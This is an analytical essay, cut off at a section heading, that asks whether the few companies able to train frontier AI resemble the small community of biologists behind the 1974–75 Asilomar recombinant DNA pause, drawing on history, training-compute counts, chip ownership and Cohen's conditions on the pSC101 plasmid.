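# Whether the few companies able to train frontier AI resemble the small community behind the Asilomar pause

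## The 1974 pause and the argument from small numbers

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms and usually copied inside bacteria. The request had no legal force, but their colleagues held off until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar, a retreat on the California coast, agreed on terms for starting again. People who want artificial intelligence (AI) companies to slow down often cite this episode as a precedent. One version of the comparison is based on small numbers, because recombinant DNA was a small field in 1974 and only a few companies today can train the most capable AI models.

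### From one shelved experiment to federal guidelines

In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the viral DNA would reproduce in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a telephone call on 28 June in which the microbiologist Robert Pollack told Berg that he was about to put genes from a tumour virus into a gut bacterium. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but he then consulted other colleagues and by the autumn had postponed that part of the work. His group made a hybrid DNA molecule in 1972 but kept it out of *E. coli*.

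Berg's method was slow and needed several unreliable enzymes. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much easier one. A single enzyme, EcoRI, cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Cohen and Boyer used it to splice genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and let the bacteria multiply the spliced DNA. Berg said the new technique "made it possible for anybody to do anything." Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the affair, also reports that he got calls from scientists who wanted his materials for alarming experiments and had not considered the hazards.

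Boyer described the method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, one of a series of informal summer meetings for specialists. With half a day of the meeting left, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the dangers. On the last morning, those still present took about half an hour to vote for a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and agreed to publish the letter. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974.

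Their report, which the press and the scientific journals carried in July, became known as the Berg letter. Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, were among the eleven signatories. It asked scientists to defer:

- making new self-copying plasmids that would bring antibiotic resistance to bacterial strains lacking it, or enable harmless strains to form toxins;
- linking DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

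The letter's signatories were less strict about experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, which they asked scientists to weigh carefully. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for an advisory committee and guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. So the moratorium was narrow and came with a date for reconsidering it. The signatories limited their list partly to improve the chance that others would accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

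About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. They sorted experiments by estimated hazard and matched each class to a level of containment. Physical containment relied on laboratory design and procedure, while biological containment used plasmids, viruses and host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. By the second day, Watson wanted the moratorium lifted without the proposed restrictions. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained how scientists might be liable if somebody fell ill, which Fredrickson says made the participants more determined to reach an agreement. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen. The NIH's new committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines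 on 23 June 1976.

The pause lasted about seven months, from the letter to the conference. Grace reports that scientists observed it universally, relying on a later account by Berg and Singer, who had helped to organise the pause.

### What training a frontier model takes

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date. It is a neural network, a very long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set these numbers, the developer gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), measures the error, and slightly changes each parameter in the direction that would have reduced that error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, then trains the model further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks.

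The total number of arithmetic operations in all this is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the main stage there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. A hypothetical but realistic model that uses a trillion parameters for every token and trains on 17 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁶ FLOP. A specialised AI chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieves 40% of that in practice, would take roughly 8,000 years to train it. Thirty thousand such chips would take a little over three months.

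A developer that buys thirty thousand chips must also make them work as one machine. A trillion parameters and the running record of their corrections do not fit in the memory of any single chip, so the developer splits the model across many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. This requires very fast links, so developers build dense clusters with their own power and cooling instead of renting idle computers around the world. The expense of these clusters keeps the number of frontier developers low.

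Once a model has been trained, anyone who has the file containing its parameters can copy it in hours and run it on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it.

### The argument in premises

Put as strictly as it allows, the argument from small numbers goes like this:

1. The 1974 moratorium held.
2. It held because few people could do the deferred experiments and those people knew one another.
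3. Few organisations can train frontier models.
4. Small numbers would do for these organisations what they did for the biologists.
5. So voluntary restraint is feasible among them.

The secret Soviet weapons programme of the 1970s is the main reason to hesitate over premise 1. Premise 2 is more open to doubt, since it singles out the field's small size from several causes. If Cohen and Boyer had really made the work possible for "anybody", the field may not have been small in the relevant sense by the time the letter appeared. Other factors could also explain what the argument attributes to size. Cohen attached conditions to the plasmid he handed out, and the NIH paid for most of the research.

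Cheaper training and better algorithms count against premise 3 because they bring more organisations within reach of the frontier. So do capable developers in China, who can add to the number without joining any American agreement. Commercial rivalry counts against premise 4, since even a group of only five companies may have far more to lose by waiting than five laboratories did. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, could make the conclusion matter less even if all four premises hold, because the companies might keep their promise while the capability they were worried about spread anyway.

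The small size of the research community might have been necessary for the 1974 pause without being sufficient. The argument from small numbers needs it to have been close to sufficient, but most of what people have said in the argument's favour supports only the claim that it was necessary.

### Who has said what about size

The usual authority for premise 2 is the British astronomer Martin Rees. Grace lists eleven factors that participants or observers thought important to Asilomar, and spends one sentence on the size of the field, saying Rees suspects that it made voluntary consensus easier. His remark dates from 2003 and does not mention AI. Rees wrote that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach by then because "the community is far larger, and competition (enhanced by commercial pressures) is more intense." This is an outsider's conjecture, and it cites size and competition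 together. Frontier AI has few developers but fierce competition, and Rees's remark does not indicate which would matter more.

Berg stressed that it mattered who employed the scientists. In a 2008 essay that Grace quotes, he advised researchers at publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late." Quartz's 2023 article *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports his view that scientists in the 1970s were free to get together and speak up because they worked in public institutions. The article contrasts this with AI, where most researchers work for private companies and "a handful of powerful companies" lead. On this view, premise 3 is true but doesn't help the argument, because the few who lead are private companies. Yet Berg also told Grace that industry later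 followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more faithfully than almost any academic centre. This only somewhat weakens the idea that companies always cheat, because the guidelines let companies keep working in safer buildings, whereas a pause would require them to stop.

Other commentators deny that the AI community is small at all. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a column by the lawyer Rahul Matthan, starts from a newer moratorium, on "mirror life". These would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, and existing immune defences might fail to recognise them. In December 2024 scientists who had been working towards such organisms called for nobody to make them. Matthan thinks the call succeeded because five conditions held at once:

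- researchers in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm;
- investors had put no money into the dangerous part of the work;
- so few people were involved that they could coordinate;
- no government was counting on winning a race to build such organisms;
- the pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

Matthan argues that AI fails all five. His evidence on size is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked for a six-month pause on frontier development. Thousands signed it, but no pause followed, and Matthan describes the community as large, multinational and divided. But he adds that the people who really mattered were the founders of the AI laboratories, and there are few of them. The disagreement with premise 3 is thus partly about whether to count the many researchers who might sign a letter or only the few executives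 who can leave a computing cluster idle.

### The comparison in 2026

In 2026 some of those executives began asking for restraint themselves. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The reason it gave was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers limit how fast they improve their models. Within a weekend, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, had publicly agreed, according to Ruwitch's (2026) report for NPR, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*.

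The speed is similar to that of the Gordon Conference, and is about what one would expect if four people can speak for most of the frontier. But their agreement was vaguer than the Berg letter, which named the experiments to defer. Amodei says explicitly in his essay that he is not asking anyone to halt training. The agreement also did not cover the whole industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against an industry-wide slowdown, according to *The AI safety debate* in The Indian Express.

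The press comparisons with Asilomar that followed disagree about premise 4. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026), Nick Fountain of *Planet Money*, NPR's economics programme, treats the slowdown as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. The summary of the same report, published as *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026), says the biologists of the 1970s solved a similar problem. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* is less hopeful. It mentions Asilomar but distinguishes scientific rivals, who may manage to restrain themselves, from commercial ones, who "rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) comes closest to stating the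 argument's conclusion, granting that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time. It lists competition, profit, President Trump's opposition and China as obstacles, and having fewer companies reduces none of them.

Small numbers can also look like a defect. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* contrasts the Academy and the scientists of 1975 with today's warnings, which come from enormously rich businessmen and concern techniques that only their own firms have mastered. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) argues that a better model is what came after Asilomar, when the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a board of ordinary residents review Harvard's plans for recombinant DNA research. Both objections concern whether a few companies should decide, not whether they could hold a pause.

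### Not advancing and not spreading

A developer can exercise restraint in two ways. It can decline to train a model more capable than the best that exists, or it can decline to spread the capabilities it has already reached. The second involves keeping the model's parameters secret, withholding the methods, and making it hard for others to train weaker models on the model's outputs, which is called distillation.

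The Berg letter asked for restraint of the first kind. The method was already public, but the feared harm would come from particular organisms that nobody had yet made, so it could be avoided if everyone able to make them refrained. There were also attempts at the second kind. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. Fredrickson recounts that Watson, who wanted the viruses for his own laboratory, listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis supplied them the following month.

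Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress also concerns the advance of AI capabilities, but his plan includes a measure against their spread, the strict limits on AI chip exports that Homeland Security Newswire mentions. Whether limiting advance or spread matters more depends on the danger. Not building a new model prevents it from escaping its developer's control. But halting frontier development would not stop criminals from carrying out cyberattacks with models they can already get.

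The two kinds also require different people to cooperate. Only organisations at or near the frontier can push it forward, so premise 3 is strongest there. A capability can spread if just one holder publishes it, and the number of holders grows as slower developers catch up, which they can keep doing throughout a pause even if the leaders keep all their promises.

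## How many could act, in 1974 and in 2026

In the second half of 1974, perhaps half a dozen laboratories had used Cohen and Boyer's method to clone DNA, which means copying spliced pieces in bacteria. By mid-2025, five companies had trained a model at least a tenth as large as the largest then known. The numbers are similar, but both depend on a strict test of who counts and grow quickly under a looser one.

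### The laboratories of 1974

The first cloning experiment was a small project. In *DNA cloning*, a memoir written forty years later, Cohen (2013) recalls that his laboratory then had a few students and postdoctoral researchers and two research assistants, and that clinical teaching took up part of his time. He and Boyer sketched the experiment on napkins in a Honolulu delicatessen in November 1972, started work after the new year, and had shown that it worked by March 1973. Boyer's laboratory supplied the enzyme and Cohen's the plasmids. Annie Chang, a technician who lived in San Francisco and worked at Stanford, carried samples between the two laboratories. Cohen gives no budget, but the experiment evidently took a few people about three months, using equipment and skills the laboratories already had.

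Few others had used the method by the time of the moratorium. In the late summer of 1973 John Morrow, who was about to move from Stanford to the Carnegie Institution in Baltimore, worked with Chang to clone frog genes that Donald Brown of Carnegie had purified. David Hogness of Stanford was the first to receive Cohen's plasmid, and his group used it to clone fruit-fly DNA. Ronald Davis, also at Stanford, reported in November 1974 that a bacterial virus could serve as the carrier instead of a plasmid, and Kenneth Murray was developing similar carriers in Edinburgh. The National Academy of Sciences' *Program, International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) lists only three speakers for the Asilomar session on work already done in joining cell DNA to plasmids, one from Stanford and two from Carnegie.

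Several of these people also signed the Berg letter. Berg's original committee consisted mostly of experts on tumour viruses. Cohen recounts that as its discussions widened to antibiotic resistance, the committee invited him, Boyer, Hogness and Davis to help with the final recommendations. Those four probably did most of the cloning in the United States at the time. So if only those already cloning had mattered, the letter would have covered nearly the whole field when it appeared.

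But the letter also had to persuade people who did not have the method yet. Cohen says requests for his plasmid began to arrive once news of the frog experiment got out, but he doesn't say how many. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who was there when Cohen and Boyer made their plan, had already thought of using the method to isolate a bacterial toxin gene. That is close to one of the experiments the letter later asked people to defer.

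The sizes of the meetings give a rough idea of how many researchers followed the subject. Fredrickson counts about 50, from 12 countries, at a 1972 workshop in Basel on the enzymes that cut DNA, and about 100, nearly all American, at an Asilomar conference on tumour viruses in January 1973. People usually quote the figure of 150 for the February 1975 Asilomar conference. However, Berg drew up the final guest list himself, and nobody attended on behalf of an organisation. The programme also includes several lawyers and a speaker from a British poultry research station. Because the 150 were invited guests, the figure leaves out most of the people who could have learned to clone DNA and includes some who would never have tried.

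Far more people could have learned the method, according to Cohen, who writes that the protocol opened genetic engineering to "virtually any laboratory having modest genetic and biochemical capabilities." As an inventor of the method, he has some reason to stress how easily others could use it, but its later use supports him. The universities' patents on it eventually had 461 licensees, presumably not counting academic laboratories, since only commercial users had to pay royalties.

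The field was small in 1974 mainly because the technique was new, not because it was expensive. Cloning also combined two specialities that had been largely separate. Boyer studied enzymes that cut DNA, while Cohen studied plasmids, which he calls a "quiet backwater" of research at the time. Once the two had published their method, newcomers could use it without having to combine the specialities themselves. The moratorium came in the short interval before those newcomers arrived in large numbers.

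### Developers by training compute

A company that wants to enter frontier AI can read about the general methods, but it has to pay for a great deal of computing power.

Frontier models are by definition the most capable ones, so the natural way to count their developers would be to include everyone whose model scores within a set distance of the best on a broad benchmark. This requires choosing both the benchmark and the distance. Training compute is a simpler measure, and regulators have used it. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ for its rules on the international spread of AI.

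Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP through mid-2025. To find candidates, it reviewed recent releases from companies known to have enough chips. It also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to have passed the threshold, so the count is based partly on capability. Forecasts for later dates include *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The table combines Epoch AI's list with that paper's median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. Its bottom row comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

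| Training compute of at least | Developers, mid-2025 | Models, mid-2025 | Models forecast by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 2 | 24 (12–38) |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 | 6 | no forecast |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 | 16 | no forecast |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 | 33 | 77 (51–119) |
| 10²³ FLOP | no count | at least 324 | no forecast |

The two developers above 10²⁶ are xAI, with Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI calls its figure for Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true value could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ adds OpenAI, Google and Meta. Lowering it to 2 × 10²⁵ adds ByteDance and Zhipu from China and Mistral from France. A threshold of 10²⁵ also adds Nvidia, Huawei, the oil company Saudi Aramco and the start-up Inflection, for a total of twelve developers.

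Even the count of twelve leaves out Alibaba and DeepSeek, Chinese developers that a count by capability would probably have included. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. DeepSeek has no model on the list, although many people regarded its R1 as a serious competitor to OpenAI's o1 in early 2025.

The figures near the top of the table are the least certain. Eight of the 33 models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no compute estimate, only a judgement that they must be above 10²⁵. Either company may have passed 10²⁶ by mid-2025. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move a developer up or down a row. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering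 and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest. The table has no observed figures for the closed models of 2026 because the list stops before them and benchmark scores are an unreliable way to estimate their compute.

Kumar and Manning base their forecasts on a projection of how much computing power the world will devote to AI. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and they divide that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI uses a different method and gets a similar result of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, or 10 to 80 under its more cautious and more aggressive assumptions. These are forecasts of models, and one developer can release several. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models in the 2025 list. If the ratio of models to developers stayed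 the same, 24 models above 10²⁶ would mean about nine developers, though this is a rough estimate.

The number of models is steadier if the threshold rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models in 2026 within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and about the same number each year until 2028. Epoch AI's median projection is 11 such models in 2030 after growth of 11% a year, which implies about seven in 2026. Five developers could produce either number if each released one to three large models a year.

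But neither forecast is much evidence of whether more companies will reach the frontier. Kumar and Manning have to assume how much of a year's training compute the largest run will use. If it uses half, at most two developers can work at that scale, and if it uses a twentieth, at most twenty can. The share has varied from 46% in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, to about 10% in 2024. They chose a distribution that favours lower shares because they expected more developers to join the leaders, so their forecast cannot serve as evidence for that expectation.

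### The price of a training run

Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and the company made similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These costs suggest that companies other than the giants may be able to afford such training.

A simple calculation gives similar figures. With chips like those in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs around $170 million. The same rate gives about $60 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's description, and about $800 million for Grok-3. These estimates exclude salaries, data, and the experiments and failed runs that come before the final one.

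Buying the machines costs far more than renting them for three months. Epoch AI estimated that the training clusters under construction in 2025 cost around $10 billion each for chips, servers and networking. It also found that investment in the largest cluster had been roughly tripling each year, and its median projection for 2030 is $200 billion. Building the largest AI data centres costs tens of billions of dollars, according to the introduction to Epoch AI's database of them. A newcomer with a few hundred million dollars could in principle match the leading models of 2025 if it could lease tens of thousands of closely linked chips. To stay at the frontier, it would need its own supply of chips or a partner that had one.

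The companies with such a supply are spending at a rate that few others could match. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, up 84% from 2024, and that projections for 2026 ranged from $600 billion to $700 billion. These totals cover all their capital investment, so they overstate spending on AI, and only part of the AI equipment trains new models. Still, the cost of entry is the clearest difference between the two cases, since a biologist who wanted to clone DNA in 1974 needed a plasmid, an enzyme and a few months.

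### Who owns the machines

A few companies also own most AI chips, but they are not quite the same companies as the leading developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owns the most. The estimates miss some owners and convert different chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents, which only approximate how useful each chip is in practice.

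OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its computing power. Its first big data centre, Colossus 1, now belongs to the merged business, SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. So Anthropic rents from at least two direct competitors.

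Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using between 10% and 15%. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the world total in January. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 30,000 H100s, that total is enough for some 500 such runs at the same time. Most of those chips are busy with other work or sit in clusters too small for such a run, but 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer a scarce amount of computing. Few single sites, or groups of well-connected ones, are big enough for a run many times larger.

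Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks those sites by the power available to their computing equipment. As of November 2026, the largest is New Carlisle, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows at 946, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The order of the three is uncertain, because about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and has passed between several companies.

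A ranking of sites is a poor way to count developers. Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else, yet it has none of the top three sites and none of the five largest planned ones. A single site may also be running many jobs for different customers, none of which is frontier training.

### Whether five to ten companies are enough

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so governance "can focus on 5-10 of the biggest companies in the world." He expected the cost of a training run to reach billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any academic group, open-source project or start-up could afford. He includes large technology companies' partners, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, in his count.

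The 2025 figures support him if "frontier" means close to the largest run. Five developers had a model within a factor of ten of Grok-3, and eight had one within a factor of about 23. The count passes ten only when the threshold drops to near 10²⁵ FLOP, almost fifty times below the largest run. Adding the chip suppliers Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI gives nine companies, which is still within the limit.

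Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if more compute stopped bringing reliable gains, if better algorithms made compute less important, or if developers learned to train across scattered sites. He also counts only companies already working on frontier models, but a pause could attract others. Microsoft is on Epoch AI's list of developers with enough hardware for large-scale training, yet neither Microsoft nor Amazon has a model among the 33. Both would have the chips to move forward if the present leaders stopped. Their position is somewhat like that of the laboratories that wrote to Cohen for his plasmid, except that there are far fewer of them and their identities are well known.

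How many companies must agree therefore depends on what they promise. A promise not to advance the frontier requires the agreement of five developers and perhaps the four suppliers. A promise not to spread an existing capability will soon require more than ten companies, because the number of models above any fixed threshold rises every year.

### A person, a laboratory or a firm

One objection is that this comparison counts people in 1974 but companies in 2026. The scientists who signed the Berg letter could promise to defer experiments because they ran the laboratories that would have done them. A frontier company may employ thousands, and its chief executive answers to a board and to investors who expect growth. On this view, five companies amount to a large community whose members often disagree.

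The objection is partly right, but the number of employees is a bad measure of how many people must agree, because a company has a chain of command. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had no power to stop a training run. A chief executive with the board's support could stop one, and thousands of employees would have to comply whether or not they had signed. In this respect a company resembles a very large laboratory. The biologists had no such authority over one another, so Berg could postpone an experiment in his own group but had to persuade everybody else.

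Boards and investors are a more serious obstacle than employees. They can replace an executive who holds back while competitors advance, so the executive's promise holds only as long as they support it. Cloud suppliers do not have to approve a pause, but they will still expect payment for the chips they have set aside, and they could lease any unused ones to a rival. A company that stops training can use many of the same chips to answer customers' requests, which reduces this cost. Kumar and Manning assume that 60% of AI computing power already goes to uses other than training released models. A pause would therefore not leave whole data centres idle, and the greater loss would be the next model and the revenue expected from it.

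Treating the company as the unit also avoids a problem of definition. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that regulators should address companies instead of models. He writes that developers update their models almost weekly, and that compute thresholds designed around initial training failed to capture reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. A pause would raise the same problem. The biologists could say which plasmids they would not make, but an AI company that promised to build no new model would have to say when an update counts as one. A promise covering all the company's training would leave less room for argument, though the company would have to give up more. Berg and Pollack could discuss an experiment by telephone without worrying about competition law, but Ball points out that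 companies risk breaking it if they share safety information without a government or another third party as go-between.

In one respect it still makes sense to count people rather than companies, because much of the skill needed to train a frontier model lies with the researchers and engineers who have done it before, and they can leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. A company that paused for long might keep its chips and secrets but lose the people who wanted to continue working, and each group that left with enough funding could start another developer.

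## Control of an essential material: the pSC101 plasmid and advanced chips

Researchers who leave a frontier company to start another still depend on someone to sell or lease them chips. Biologists who wanted to clone foreign DNA in 1973 and early 1974 similarly depended on Stanley Cohen, who had the plasmid pSC101. He set conditions on its use months before the Berg letter called for a pause. Those conditions are the closest parallel in the affair to current proposals for controlling AI chips.

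### Why cloning depended on one plasmid

A loose piece of foreign DNA does not copy itself inside a bacterium, so it needs a carrier, or vector. A vector for Cohen and Boyer's method had to copy itself in *E. coli* and carry a gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, that let the experimenter kill all the bacteria that had not taken it up. EcoRI also had to cut the vector without damaging or separating the DNA needed for either function. The large plasmid the two laboratories first used was unsuitable because EcoRI cut it into many pieces, and the piece that could copy itself had no detectable resistance gene. EcoRI cuts pSC101 in only one place, which leaves self-copying and resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline on a single piece.

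pSC101 was not difficult to make. Cohen at first thought he had produced it by breaking up a larger plasmid in a stirring device, and later found that it was a natural plasmid that had contaminated his samples. It was scarce only because nobody had yet shown that any other vector worked.

Cohen first withheld the plasmid to protect his credit for the work, not for safety. In the autumn of 1973, a few days after experiments showed that bacteria would copy frog DNA, David Hogness asked him for it. Cohen (2009), in *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, an oral history recorded in 1995, recalls that he was inclined to agree until Boyer asked whether he was crazy. Cohen was a junior scientist, and he feared that Hogness, who was internationally known, would get the credit for cloning animal DNA. He offered to hand over the plasmid on the day his first paper appeared, or to collaborate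 in the meantime. Hogness declined to collaborate, and Berg, who headed Hogness's department, was furious. According to Cohen, Morrow told him that Hogness then took some of the plasmid from Morrow's refrigerator, and Hogness later said he regretted what he had done. Cohen gave in a few weeks before his paper came out in November. This is only Cohen's side of the quarrel, recalled two decades later, but it suggests that even the only holder of an essential material could not keep it from a determined colleague for long.

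### What recipients had to accept

Cohen set down his terms for other laboratories in a memo of 27 August 1974, *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments* (1974), written the month after the Berg letter appeared. Anyone who wanted pSC101 had to agree:

- not to use it to put DNA from cancer-causing viruses, or from viruses that cause human disease, into bacteria;
- not to create combinations of antibiotic resistance unknown in nature;
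- not to pass the plasmid to anyone outside their own laboratory.

Cohen wrote in 1974 that he "required a statement" about the viruses before he sent the plasmid. In 1995 he remembered a looser procedure, in which a covering letter set out the understanding and nobody signed a form. Both accounts can be true if recipients gave their assurances in ordinary correspondence. He kept a record of who had the plasmid, partly so he could warn them if something went wrong. In September 1974 he sent a list of recipients to Richard Roblin, one of the Berg letter's signatories.

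The condition on resistance came from Cohen's own research into how resistance spreads between bacteria. He says he was worried about that spread before the Gordon Conference. To test whether DNA could move between unrelated bacteria, he and Chang chose a *Staphylococcus* gene for penicillin resistance because *E. coli* strains already had that trait.

Cohen called his terms "somewhat less stringent" than those of the Berg letter. The letter covered all animal viruses, while his terms covered only those known to cause cancer or human disease. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues also asked scientists not to give harmless bacteria the ability to make toxins, which Cohen's terms did not mention. But they could only urge scientists to join them, whereas Cohen could refuse to send the plasmid.

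Cohen knew of no recipient who had broken the agreement, despite what he called his "obvious lack of ability to enforce compliance" once the plasmid had left his laboratory. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody did, because he would have learned of a breach only if somebody published the work or talked about it, and he was writing to persuade. In the memo, he urged a colleague who was about to discuss the subject in England to stress that scientists had regulated themselves even before the letter. He was afraid that newspaper coverage would encourage outsiders to impose strict rules. Even so, he admitted that a very few scientists might have been prepared to do hazardous experiments. The condition on viruses did rule out work that some people wanted to do. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of those who asked for plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg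 had given up, and that Berg was shocked to hear of it.

### How the control ended

Cohen wrote in his memo that pSC101 was the only proven vector for "almost a year". Published alternatives took a little longer. In September 1974 Boyer and collaborators at other universities reported that ColE1, a plasmid that makes many copies of itself in each cell, could carry foreign DNA. In October Alain Rambach and Pierre Tiollais, and separately Noreen and Kenneth Murray, described modified forms of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. EcoRI cuts natural lambda in too many places, so both groups had removed some of those sites. Ronald Davis's version followed in November, about a year and a half after Cohen and Boyer first showed that their method worked.

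These dates matter for the argument from small numbers because the moratorium lasted until February 1975. For its last few months, a biologist could clone DNA without accepting any terms from Cohen. His conditions may well have prevented some dangerous experiments between late 1973 and the summer of 1974, but they can't explain why scientists kept observing the pause through the winter.

Others besides Cohen also handed out vectors. In *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory*, another oral history, Mary Betlach (2002) describes the ones she made as Boyer's technician. She found pSC101 large and awkward, and it made few copies of itself per cell. She cut it up together with a plasmid that made many copies, joined the fragments more or less at random, and selected for tetracycline resistance. One result was pMB9, a small vector with the resistance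 gene from pSC101 and the copying machinery of the other plasmid. She sent it all over the world before publishing anything about it, and could not recall attaching any restrictions. She gives no date, so pMB9 may have come too late to weaken Cohen's terms while they mattered. But it shows how easily someone with a controlled material could use it to make an uncontrolled one.

Boyer could have controlled cloning more tightly than Cohen did, because the method needed the enzyme EcoRI as much as it needed pSC101. His student Robert Yoshimori had found the enzyme by screening drug-resistant bacteria from the university hospital, in a sample from a woman with a urinary tract infection. In the interview *Wonderful Life* (Gitschier 2009), Boyer says that nobody found the enzyme in any other organism for 15 years. Purifying it was also slow. When Betlach arrived in 1972, the laboratory tested samples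 in an ultracentrifuge that held six at a time and took all day.

Yet Boyer gave EcoRI away. When Berg telephoned to ask for some, Boyer agreed, and Yoshimori supplied enough "to last a lifetime". Boyer mentions no conditions. Berg's group used the enzyme to discover the sticky ends that it leaves. Norman Salzman's laboratory at the NIH also received some, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes Boyer's laboratory as a major source of the enzyme. Because an enzyme preparation gets used up, Boyer could have sent small amounts and asked each time what they were for, but he gave up that possibility by sending a lifetime's supply.

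### Who supplies advanced chips

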